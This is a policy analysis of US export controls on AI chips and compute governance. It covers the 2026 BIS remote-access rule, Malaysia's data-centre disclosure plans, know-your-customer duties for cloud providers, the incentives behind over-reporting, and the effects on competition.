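An earlier Nvidia condition told its cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A 49% cap helps Nvidia's partners stay below that threshold, but still lets Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power.

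Customers that Nvidia turns away may also find chips elsewhere. Huang told the senators that smuggled chips had come "from our customers' customers' customer". A private ban therefore needs to bind resellers too, and resellers need to know who is banned.

### Pressure on governments

BIS chose the five countries in the November 2026 rule because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026). The four in South-East Asia were already among the largest importers of AI chips. McGuire told ChinaTalk that BIS presumably added Brazil because the country is building large data centres for ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) and others.

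The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS has also said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports and lowering their export-control status, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

Malaysia has a lot to lose from restricted access to AI chips. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and has approved 117 projects, of which 55 have begun operating. Its government introduced export controls on American AI chips in 2025, after pressure from Washington.

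Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix changed quickly in November 2026. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate the company, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). BIS released its rule four days later. By 18 November, Malaysian officials were investigating the company. Johari also accepted the American terms, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip". The threat to Malaysia's chip supply probably contributed to this change, but the scandal over Megaspeed was also growing and may have been enough by itself.

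Malaysia's planned disclosure rules for data centres would cover only chips under US export controls, and the government expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

Power use, which operators would have to disclose, is only a rough check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000 watts, so 10 megawatts could run about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, before counting cooling and other equipment. Johari didn't say whether operators would have to disclose serial numbers or admit inspectors. Operators would also have to pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. This may help more than intended, because it would make it expensive to keep an empty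 building as cover for smuggling.

The Malaysian government also lacks basic information. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", when he asked the United States for a list of buyers. BIS could supply much of that list from its licence applications and the exporters' monthly reports. Malaysian customs could then compare the list with its own records, which would give BIS the second report that the monthly system lacks.

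*OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance* proposes extending this kind of pressure worldwide. It suggests rating countries with lax registration laws and organisations with poor records as "high risk", so that transfers to them would face more scrutiny. Organisations that repeatedly broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips everywhere. An accompanying treaty would require governments to enforce the register and fund the national body responsible for it. Governments would also meet regularly under the treaty to put pressure on those that fell behind.

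A country rating gives honest firms a reason to lobby their government for better enforcement, but it also penalises them for smuggling by other firms in their country. Basing the rating on a published measure, such as the share of sampled chips that inspectors could find, would make it fairer and a better incentive. Governments would then know what to improve, and a rival government would find it harder to lower their rating for other reasons.

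*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty whose members would agree not to use advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. Countries that stayed out would have restricted access to the most advanced chips. This gives a country without its own chip industry a strong reason to join, as long as all the main suppliers are members. The proposal is likely to work better on Malaysia than on China, which can make its own chips. A country that can do so has much less to lose, and cutting it off gives it another reason to make them.

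### When a cut-off is believable

A firm or government will discount a threat if carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. President Trump's rescue of ZTE gave large companies some reason to expect leniency. The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and its listing of Megaspeed, and during that time it held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

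Nvidia itself would be even harder to punish in this way. According to Schneider's *Jensen Returns*, its board reinstated Huang on the day of the Megaspeed listing and said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". A government that takes this much interest in who runs Nvidia is unlikely to stop it from exporting.

Smaller sanctions are more believable because they are easier to impose. ChinaTalk argues that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", after the French bank that pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking US sanctions. The bank survived, but it paid nearly $9 billion, and for a year a New York regulator suspended some of the dollar clearing it needed. A large cloud provider that filed false reports could similarly lose its exemption in the five countries for a year and have to apply for licences there like everyone else. BIS could impose that on Microsoft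 much more easily than a total ban.

Automatic rules are harder to bargain away. If three missed reports always suspended a company's exemption, the company would have nobody to lobby until the suspension had begun. Congress could go further and require BIS to refuse licences in specified cases, an option that Schneider's guests discuss.

The United States can more easily threaten to restrict chips to the five countries because American-owned data centres there can still receive them. Thailand came under the licensing rule despite being a US treaty ally, so an alliance does not protect a country from licensing requirements, though it might protect it from a ban. Nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but exempted India in 2008 even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large, friendly country that broke a chip treaty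 might expect a similar exemption.

A register for AI safety would also have to influence American developers, so Congress would have to let a regulator stop chip sales to a developer that hid chips. Most developers need newer chips every year or two to keep up with their rivals, so the threat would normally be serious. The threat would fail if a developer believed that one secret training run could put it permanently ahead, because the developer would already have the chips for that run and might not care about the next generation.

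## Cloud providers' duty to know and report their tenants

A rented cloud chip stays in its rack while its users change, sometimes by the hour, so confirming its location doesn't show who is using it. That information has to come from the cloud provider, which knows who opened the account, who pays, where people log in from and how many chips they are using, but usually not what they are computing. A tenant that isn't allowed to use the chips won't volunteer its own matching records.

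A rental can also end before anyone reports it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. A tenant with 20,000 similar chips would use that many chip-hours in six days, but OHGOOD gives providers seven days to report a new rental. Anyone who wants 20,000 chips at once usually has to reserve them well in advance, so the duty to report a large rental should begin when the parties sign the contract.

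### Proposals before 2026

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for computing power, modelled on the duties of banks. Government and industry would agree on a threshold of computing power and revise it as technology changed. Above that threshold, providers would verify their customers, keep records and report anyone who fitted a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. One attraction was that a government could tell a provider to end one customer's rental without affecting the others, whereas it can't recall a chip after a sale.

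In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, not on export control law, and it left out American customers. The department had not finalised it when President Biden left office. Unlike the November 2026 remote-access rule, the proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia.

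BIS has since imposed a similar duty on some data centres in China. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, published in the Federal Register, requires licensed buyers to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland, so the duty now applies to few new chips.

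### The data-centre control, step by step

Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent H100s from a data centre in Osaka. Japan isn't one of the countries where every shipment needs a licence, so what matters is how much computing power the tenant gets. The threshold is 12 million TPP, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The data centre can therefore offer the company up to 757 H100s, or 94 full servers of eight, without exceeding the limit. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s, 223 B300s or four of Nvidia's large GB300 racks are enough to exceed it.

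At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a tenant can now cross the threshold using a small part of a data centre that would not have attracted attention then. A tenant below the threshold can still do a useful amount of computing, because the threshold limits how many chips the tenant has at once and not how long it keeps them. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 757 H100s in about five months.

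Moving some of the chips to another city doesn't necessarily lower the total. If the tenant has 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Seoul, and a network lets the two sites share work, they count as linked data centres and the total is 12.7 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear about whether to combine chips rented to unrelated Chinese companies. If the Osaka data centre rents 500 H100s to each of three such companies, the count could be 500 for each or 1,500 in total.

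The control also covers indirect access. A licence is needed if a Japanese customer of the data centre trains a model for a Chinese company, helps to train one or supplies the company with models. The operator therefore has to know something about its customers' customers, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that existing rental contracts may give it no right to ask.

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer of the chips. If the Osaka operator bought the chips lawfully and takes on the Chinese tenant a year later, the operator needs the licence, even if another firm imported them. Katten says suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this in writing.

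Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's publication, to obtain a licence. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule does not define "significant" in this provision and, according to WilmerHale, does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from.

The deadline gives the operators with the most to report an incentive to withhold information. An operator that has rented 60% of its capacity to one Chinese company since 2024 is above the 50% limit that BIS reads into its 2023 rule, so applying would mean telling BIS about a possible violation. An operator that has rented out 40% has less to fear. BIS encourages firms to disclose past violations, and Katten advise them to talk to a lawyer first. BIS would probably get more complete applications if it promised not to penalise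 old rentals that operators reported by the deadline.

The rule also excludes commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content. The system must do nothing else, so one that also generates text or images does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the computing power provided and the checks it made. But the same chips could also train a chatbot, and the provider's billing records would look the same. BIS would need evidence of what software the tenant runs to rely on this exclusion. Katten also found that the rule's preamble contradicts the exclusion by saying that providers serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

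### When a data centre won't name its tenants

A supplier has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls its tenants, and be able to show them to BIS. Lawyers describe the consequence differently if the data centre refuses to share these checks. Holland & Knight write that the supplier will be presumed to know of a forbidden use, while an article in National Law Review mentions only a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

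The text supports the stricter reading. Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), a refusal is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier can resolve it before proceeding. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

The difference matters if a supplier ships anyway, because under the presumption the supplier must show how it resolved the matter, perhaps with tenants' contracts or evidence from a visit. A careful supplier will refuse the order, so a data centre that keeps its tenants secret risks being unable to buy more chips.

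This is better at getting data centres to hand over a tenant list than at ensuring the list is true. The supplier wants the sale, so it has little reason to check for false entries. BIS could compare a sample of these lists with the data centres' billing records. It could also ask for the lists directly, since outside the recommender exclusion the rule creates no regular report of tenants to BIS and the names otherwise stay in suppliers' files.

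The answers also go out of date. A supplier must have "knowledge" at the time of the sale, but the data centre may take on a new tenant a week later. The operator is then responsible, but no supplier is waiting for its answer, so the presumption seems to add little. A duty to update the list every month would solve much of this problem.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS has authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power looks more like a service, and BIS's earlier advice treated it as one. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule. This may help explain why the rule departs from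 BIS's earlier advice.

BIS could reasonably reply that the Export Control Reform Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, and that this definition does not require the item to move. An agency may also ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, simply to avoid a lawsuit.

BIS has its strongest case when a supplier ships chips knowing that a forbidden tenant will use them, because it has long restricted exports by end use. Its case is weaker against an Osaka operator that changes tenants without buying or selling anything. It is weaker still for rentals from before the rule, when firms could cite BIS's own advice.

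A court may not settle this soon, because the Act exempts BIS from the law under which companies normally challenge federal regulations. The best test may come when a firm contests a penalty. Meanwhile, the doubt weakens deterrence. If a provider faces a 15% chance of punishment but thinks a court is 30% likely to throw the penalty out, it sees only a 10.5% chance of a lasting penalty.

Congress could remove most of the doubt. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). It had not become law by early December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and has provisions meant to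 stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Like the Chip Security Act, it was due to go into the pending defence bill, according to Eastland. A new law would make future penalties legally safer, but it probably wouldn't strengthen BIS's claims about rentals in 2023 or 2024.

### Splitting a large rental into small ones

Any threshold gives a tenant a reason to stay just below it. A Chinese developer that wants 10,000 H100s could rent up to 757 from each of 14 unconnected providers. Each provider could truthfully report that its customer was below the limit.

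A developer can easily split small experiments across sites. Answering users' questions with a finished model is also easy to split, because each group of chips can handle different users. Training one large model is harder to split because the chips have to exchange results constantly and links between distant sites are slow, but methods for training across several sites are improving. A developer that connected the 14 sites might turn them into linked data centres in the legal sense, but none of the 14 providers would necessarily know.

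A developer can also split its use at one provider by opening several accounts through shell companies. If the rule counts each Chinese tenant separately, two shells could each rent 700 H100s without a licence. If it counts all Chinese tenants together, openly Chinese shells wouldn't get around the limit, and the developer would also have to hide who owns them.

How well ownership checks work against shell companies depends on who performs them. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States. So when a cloud provider relies on a company's registration papers, the firm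 that set up the company may never have asked who owned it.

American banks have to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, and one person who controls it. Five owners with 20% each all fall below that threshold. The November 2026 rule refers to direct or indirect "ownership or control" without a 25% threshold, which makes it harder to evade but makes it harder for an honest provider to know when it has checked enough.

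Providers can also use behaviour to link accounts. Accounts that share a payment card, log in from the same IP addresses or run identical software probably have the same user. Gathering this evidence takes little extra work, because providers already collect much of it for billing and security. However, it can't link accounts at different providers, and a careful tenant can use separate cards and IP addresses.

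Pooling reports addresses the problem of developers splitting their chips across providers. Each provider would tell a central body about every tenant with more than, say, 100 H100s, naming the tenant's ultimate parent company. Software would then add up the chips for each parent. A developer with 700 H100s at each of 14 providers would appear once, with 9,800 chips and 155 million TPP, nearly 13 times the threshold.

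A low reporting floor isn't enough by itself, because the developer could split its rentals among shell companies whose accounts are too small to report. Hiding 10,000 H100s this way would take 100 accounts. If each shell company cost $20,000 to set up and run, the total would be $2 million, or about 1% of the $175 million a year it costs to rent the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The central body would therefore also need the payment and login evidence to find accounts that belong together but have different stated owners. Providers will object to revealing their customers, so there would need to be strict limits on who can see the pooled data.

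Some of the ways banks share information might suit cloud providers better than a full pool. Under section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act, American investigators can send banks a list of suspects and ask which of them have accounts. The same section protects banks that share suspicions about laundering with one another. Singapore's central bank went further in April 2024 by launching COSMIC, a platform where six large banks exchange information on customers who show enough warning signs. Its priorities include shell companies and the financing of weapons proliferation, which are similar to the problem with chips.

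Asking cloud providers about a named suspect exposes few customers, but pooling the providers' customer data can also reveal a developer that nobody suspects. Finding such developers matters more for AI safety than for export control, because a safety regulator would want to find any developer with enough computing power, including American ones with nothing suspicious about their ownership.

### Too many reports

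Banks have reported on their customers for decades, and their experience shows how a duty to report can encourage useless reports. American banks must file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. A bank may face a large fine for missing a launderer but loses almost nothing by filing a useless report.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how fines affect banks' reports of suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank watches its customers and privately judges how suspicious each one is. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and it has limited time to investigate. A moderate fine for missed launderers makes the bank watch carefully and report the worst cases. If the fine is too high, the bank reports every customer to avoid being fined. The government then receives more reports but learns nothing from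 them.

An invented example for cloud providers shows the effect. Suppose providers have 10,000 tenants between them, of whom 50 look very suspicious (each with a 40% chance of being forbidden), 450 look slightly odd (2%) and 9,500 look ordinary (0.02%). That makes about 31 forbidden tenants. A report costs $1,000 to file, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a forbidden tenant that nobody reported. A provider files a report when

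chance that the tenant is forbidden × 10% × fine > $1,000

If the authorities can investigate 100 reports and can't tell which ones worried the provider most, this happens:

| Fine for a missed tenant | Tenants reported | Forbidden tenants among them | Found by investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| $1 million | 500 | 29 | About 6 |
| $100 million | 10,000 | 31 | Fewer than 1 |

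Raising the fine a thousandfold adds 11 forbidden tenants to the pile and makes all of them nearly impossible to find.

Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging a fee for each report. With a fine of $1 million, a fee of $5,000 would stop providers from reporting slightly odd tenants, because the expected fine for leaving one out is only $2,000. They would still report very suspicious tenants, because the expected fine for leaving one out is $40,000. Legislators may find it hard to defend charging firms for helping the police, but a government could get a similar effect by making providers rank their reports.

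Actual filings fit the model fairly well. American banks and similar institutions filed about 163,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2000 and 567,000 in 2006. During that period, Congress tightened the law after the September 2001 attacks, and penalties grew. FinCEN, which receives the reports, got about 4.6 million from all types of firms in fiscal year 2023. Part of the increase must reflect new duties, more electronic payments and better detection.

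The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their reporting in 2017. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up question from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter duties, and its 4% figure would leave out any reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, most said they had used banks' reports in their investigations. Even so, much of the banks' effort probably goes into filings that nobody needs.

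### What a cloud duty should penalise

Firms over-report when they can be punished for failing to be suspicious. This is much less of a problem if the duty depends on facts that the firm can count. Banks, for example, must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect anything, and federal law makes it a crime to split up cash deposits to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

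A cloud provider could likewise report every tenant that rents more than a fixed number of chips, wherever the tenant is from. The provider wouldn't have to guess whether a parent company was secretly Chinese, and the regulator could combine its reports with intelligence that no provider has. There would be far fewer reports than in banking. Even if providers worldwide rented out the equivalent of 10 million H100s, no more than about 13,200 tenants could have 758 each. A threshold of 100 chips, to catch tenants who split their rentals, would raise the maximum to 100,000 tenants, which software could handle. Splitting a rental to avoid being reported should be an offence for the tenant and for any provider that helps.

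The fine for hiding a large tenant can then be high, because a provider that knows its own chip count has no reason to report every tenant. At $2 per chip-hour, a tenant with 1,000 H100s pays $17.5 million a year. If 30% of that is profit and the chance of punishment is 15%, the fine has to be at least $35 million for each year the provider hides the tenant to outweigh that profit.

Providers should pay a separate, smaller fine for skipping identity checks, whether or not the tenant turns out to be forbidden. If a proper check costs $2,000 and auditors examine 5% of the files, a fine of $40,000 per missing check is enough to offset the expected savings from skipping it. Banking regulators already punish such failures. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties after leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years.

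Providers should still be able to report suspicions, such as several accounts that seem to have the same user. But a provider that made the required checks and was fooled should pay no penalty for failing to suspect a tenant. Otherwise it would report all its tenants as suspicious, as the bank does in Takáts's model.

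## Effects on competition

A cloud provider that questions its customers may lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. Chip sellers face the same problem, so voluntary checks can fail even when all the sellers would earn more if everyone checked.

### Careful sellers lose customers

Suppose two server builders, A and B, share a market. Honest buyers bring in $100 million of profit a year, and suspicious buyers, whom a proper check would turn away, bring in $40 million. Checking costs a builder $5 million a year. It also slows orders down, so if only one builder checks, honest buyers worth $10 million of profit move to the other. If anyone serves the suspicious buyers, the chips reach China and the government restricts exports to the region, which costs each builder $30 million. Their yearly profits are then:

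| | B checks | B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A $45 million, B $45 million | A $5 million, B $70 million |
| A doesn't check | A $70 million, B $5 million | A $40 million, B $40 million |

If B checks, A earns $45 million by checking and $70 million by not checking. If B doesn't check, A earns $5 million by checking and $40 million by not checking. A therefore earns more by not checking in either case, and so does B. As a result, they earn $40 million each, when they would have earned $45 million each if both had checked. The cost of restrictions in the example is realistic, because the licences that BIS now requires for Malaysia and four other countries burden careful suppliers as well as careless ones.

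If the expected fine is above $35 million, builder A does better by checking, whatever builder B does. If it is $30 million, A should check only if it thinks B will too. A common rule therefore helps partly by giving each firm a reason to expect its rival to check.

A rule that binds only A is much worse. If B is a foreign company that officials can't reach, A checks and earns $5 million, B earns $70 million, and the same chips still reach China. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the Chip Security Act would likewise burden responsible American companies and do little to stop evaders. This is a good argument for extending the rule to foreign resellers, but a weaker one for having no rule, since voluntary checks break down too.

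Car emissions tests provide some evidence of this pressure. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Chip sellers probably face less of this pressure while chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting.

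Rewards can also change the figures in the table. CSIS suggests giving easier access to American technology to firms that verify voluntarily. In the example, faster licences would have to be worth more than $35 million a year to a builder that checks. Huizenga (2026) would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt security mechanisms, but does not specify them.

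### Costs for small firms

The November 2026 remote-access rule runs to 132 pages, according to National Law Review, and a neocloud with 20 employees has to understand it just as Microsoft does. Suppose compliance staff and software cost any provider $400,000 a year, plus $10 a chip to keep its entries correct. If every chip earns $2 an hour, the burden varies greatly with size:

| Chips | Yearly compliance cost | Cost per chip | Share of revenue |
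|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $405,000 | $810 | 4.6% |
| 5,000 | $450,000 | $90 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | $1.4 million | $14 | 0.08% |

At a 30% profit margin, compliance would take about 15% of the smallest provider's profit.

European privacy law suggests that such rules can also hurt small firms by changing which suppliers customers trust. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing in May 2018, limits how firms use personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%, and concentration among them had risen by 17%. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook.

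Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because those suppliers offered a better product or lower legal risk. A data centre that needs a licence might similarly buy from a well-known server builder instead of a small distributor, even if the distributor is honest.

Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Concentration there rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% above its original level at the end of the year. Weak enforcement may partly explain the rebound, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. The number of suppliers per website had also been growing for years, which makes the longer-run effect hard to measure. If BIS enforced chip rules strictly, a shift towards large suppliers could last longer.

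Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share. The researchers suspect this is because GDPR fines depend on a firm's worldwide revenue, so a website could risk a large fine for the sake of a few visitors. A distributor that sells a handful of servers in Thailand each year might likewise stop selling there, which would leave its customers with fewer sellers to choose from.

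Size thresholds can spare small firms some compliance costs. In countries where only the data-centre control applies, an independent provider with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the limit, though its supplier may still ask about its tenants.

A size threshold would work badly for resellers, because smugglers imitate small resellers or set up their own. If resellers with sales under $5 million were exempt, a smuggler could divert $100 million worth of chips through 21 of them. It would be better to keep the duty for small resellers and make it cheaper to meet. If a thorough check costs $200,000, five distributors that each check the same data centre spend $1 million in total. A shared service could do one check and charge each distributor $40,000. Banks already do something similar through SWIFT's KYC Registry, where a bank uploads its documents once for other banks to consult. With a shared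 service, one bad check would mislead all five distributors, so each should remain responsible for warning signs in its own dealings with the buyer.

Chip makers could share the cost of location verification too. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs would be negligible for Nvidia, which takes in nearly $100 billion a quarter, but a start-up selling $200 million worth of chips a year would have to spend 1 to 6% of its revenue on the servers. A network open to every maker would remove most of that disadvantage. It wouldn't have to be built from scratch, since Transformer notes that a demonstration with H100s used Google's existing cloud servers.

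### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, argues that tracking would drive customers away. On 3 March 2026, it said it opposed the illicit diversion of chips but could not support blanket mandates for the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act (SIA 2026). It warned that rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. The association, CCIA and other industry groups want NIST, the government's standards institute, and the chip industry to evaluate the technology before Congress requires anything. Another trade group, ITI (2025), warned that Chinese makers could advertise their chips as "tracking-free".

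Satellite makers have used that kind of advertising before. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A former congressman who voted for the law and now regrets its effects wrote in Townhall that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free". As a more recent warning, CSIS points to July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any back door.

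The cost of tracking alone is unlikely to drive buyers away. Keeping a chip's entry correct costs $10 a year, or $50 over five years, which is about 0.1% of the price of a $40,000 chip. Fear of losing the chips is a much stronger reason to switch. If a government spends $400 million on a cluster and sees a 5% chance that the US government will disable it, avoiding that risk is worth $20 million.

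Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, replies that the Chip Security Act lets companies choose their own method, and that a timed signal can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. This addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of a shutdown. The bill does not call for a kill switch, but Infobae reports that its co-sponsor Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that tracking is a first step toward such controls.

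Six companies argued in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026 that location verification would reassure buyers and officials and so "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The signatories included GeoComply, which checks users' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video, and the hardware companies Multibeam and Fortaegis. NBC News points out that the signatories would probably benefit from the requirements. The bill's lead sponsors also wrote to the Commerce Secretary that verification could "open new markets" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

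Chip makers also have an interest in the outcome, and Nvidia has spent heavily to protect its sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in 2025 the company led the lobbying that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips.

Buyers can switch suppliers only if another supplier has chips to sell. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't make enough chips even for China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei had also recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

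Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should perform about 2 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, roughly the same as the H100 that Nvidia launched in 2022. The Ascend 980, planned for 2029, should reach 7.2 quadrillion, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for the R200 that Nvidia scheduled for the end of 2026. Huawei makes up for this by linking many chips together, which uses a lot of electricity.

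Chinese buyers are already replacing Nvidia's AI chips with Huawei's. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. That gave Nvidia 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The main causes were American limits on sales and the Chinese government's support for domestic chips. The figures show that buyers use Huawei's chips when they can't get Nvidia's best ones, but they provide little evidence about whether buyers would give up an Nvidia chip to avoid reporting its location.

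Concerns about sovereignty can influence buyers even before any tracking law passes. In September 2026 Malaysia's government was seriously considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million. If it chose them, it would be the first foreign government known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. The project is meant to give Malaysia more control over national data, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. However, the project is small, at about 0.5% of the data-centre investment that Malaysia has attracted since 2021. Switching also carries legal risk, because American officials have warned that using the 910C could violate US export rules.

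For the next year or two, most large buyers outside China probably have no good alternative to American chips. The risk that they switch to Huawei will grow if its factories catch up with demand. If they did switch, American chip makers would lose customers and a safety register would lose information, because an American scheme wouldn't record Huawei's chips unless China joined it.

### Tracking tools and market power

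If Nvidia can see the data that Fleet Intelligence gathers about customers' chips, the data may help it in negotiations. A neocloud whose chips are always busy needs more of them soon and will probably pay a higher price. A sudden drop in activity might mean that the neocloud has moved work to AMD's chips. Nvidia has also invested in neoclouds such as CoreWeave, so it could have a reason to use data about their competitors.

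A rule could limit this by letting the chip maker collect only what the location check needs, which is the chip's identity, its signature and the reply time. The European Union's Data Act already forbids makers of connected products to use customers' data in ways that undermine their commercial position, but it probably doesn't cover cloud servers, because it excludes products whose main function is processing data for someone other than the user. A chip register would need its own ban, and someone to audit the chip maker's compliance.

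Nvidia also has a head start in verifying chip location. If BIS accepted Fleet Intelligence as proof of location before competitors had an approved tool, AMD's customers might have to pay for inspections instead. BIS could avoid this by setting a technical standard that any maker can meet. It could also require one program to work with every brand, so a neocloud with both Nvidia and AMD chips wouldn't have to run two systems.

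Companies that rent out chips of their own design can have a different advantage, because no outside supplier asks about their tenants. Google, for example, puts many of its AI chips in its own data centres and rents out the computing power. When Nvidia sells to a foreign data centre, it has to collect evidence about that data centre's tenants, and the two companies' records can be compared. When Google is both the supplier and the operator, there is no second company's record to compare. A register should therefore require an entry whenever a company installs a chip, even if the chip was never sold, and apply the same tenant checks to Google as to a neocloud that buys from Nvidia.

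The exemption for US-headquartered companies favours American clouds more directly. Suppose an American provider and a Malaysian one each order 10,000 chips for data centres in Johor, and only the Malaysian firm has to wait three months for a licence. At $2 per chip-hour, the American firm could earn $43 million before its competitor opens, and it might sign the best customers to long contracts. BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that an American parent company is easier to punish, but a Malaysian firm could offer similar security by posting a bond.

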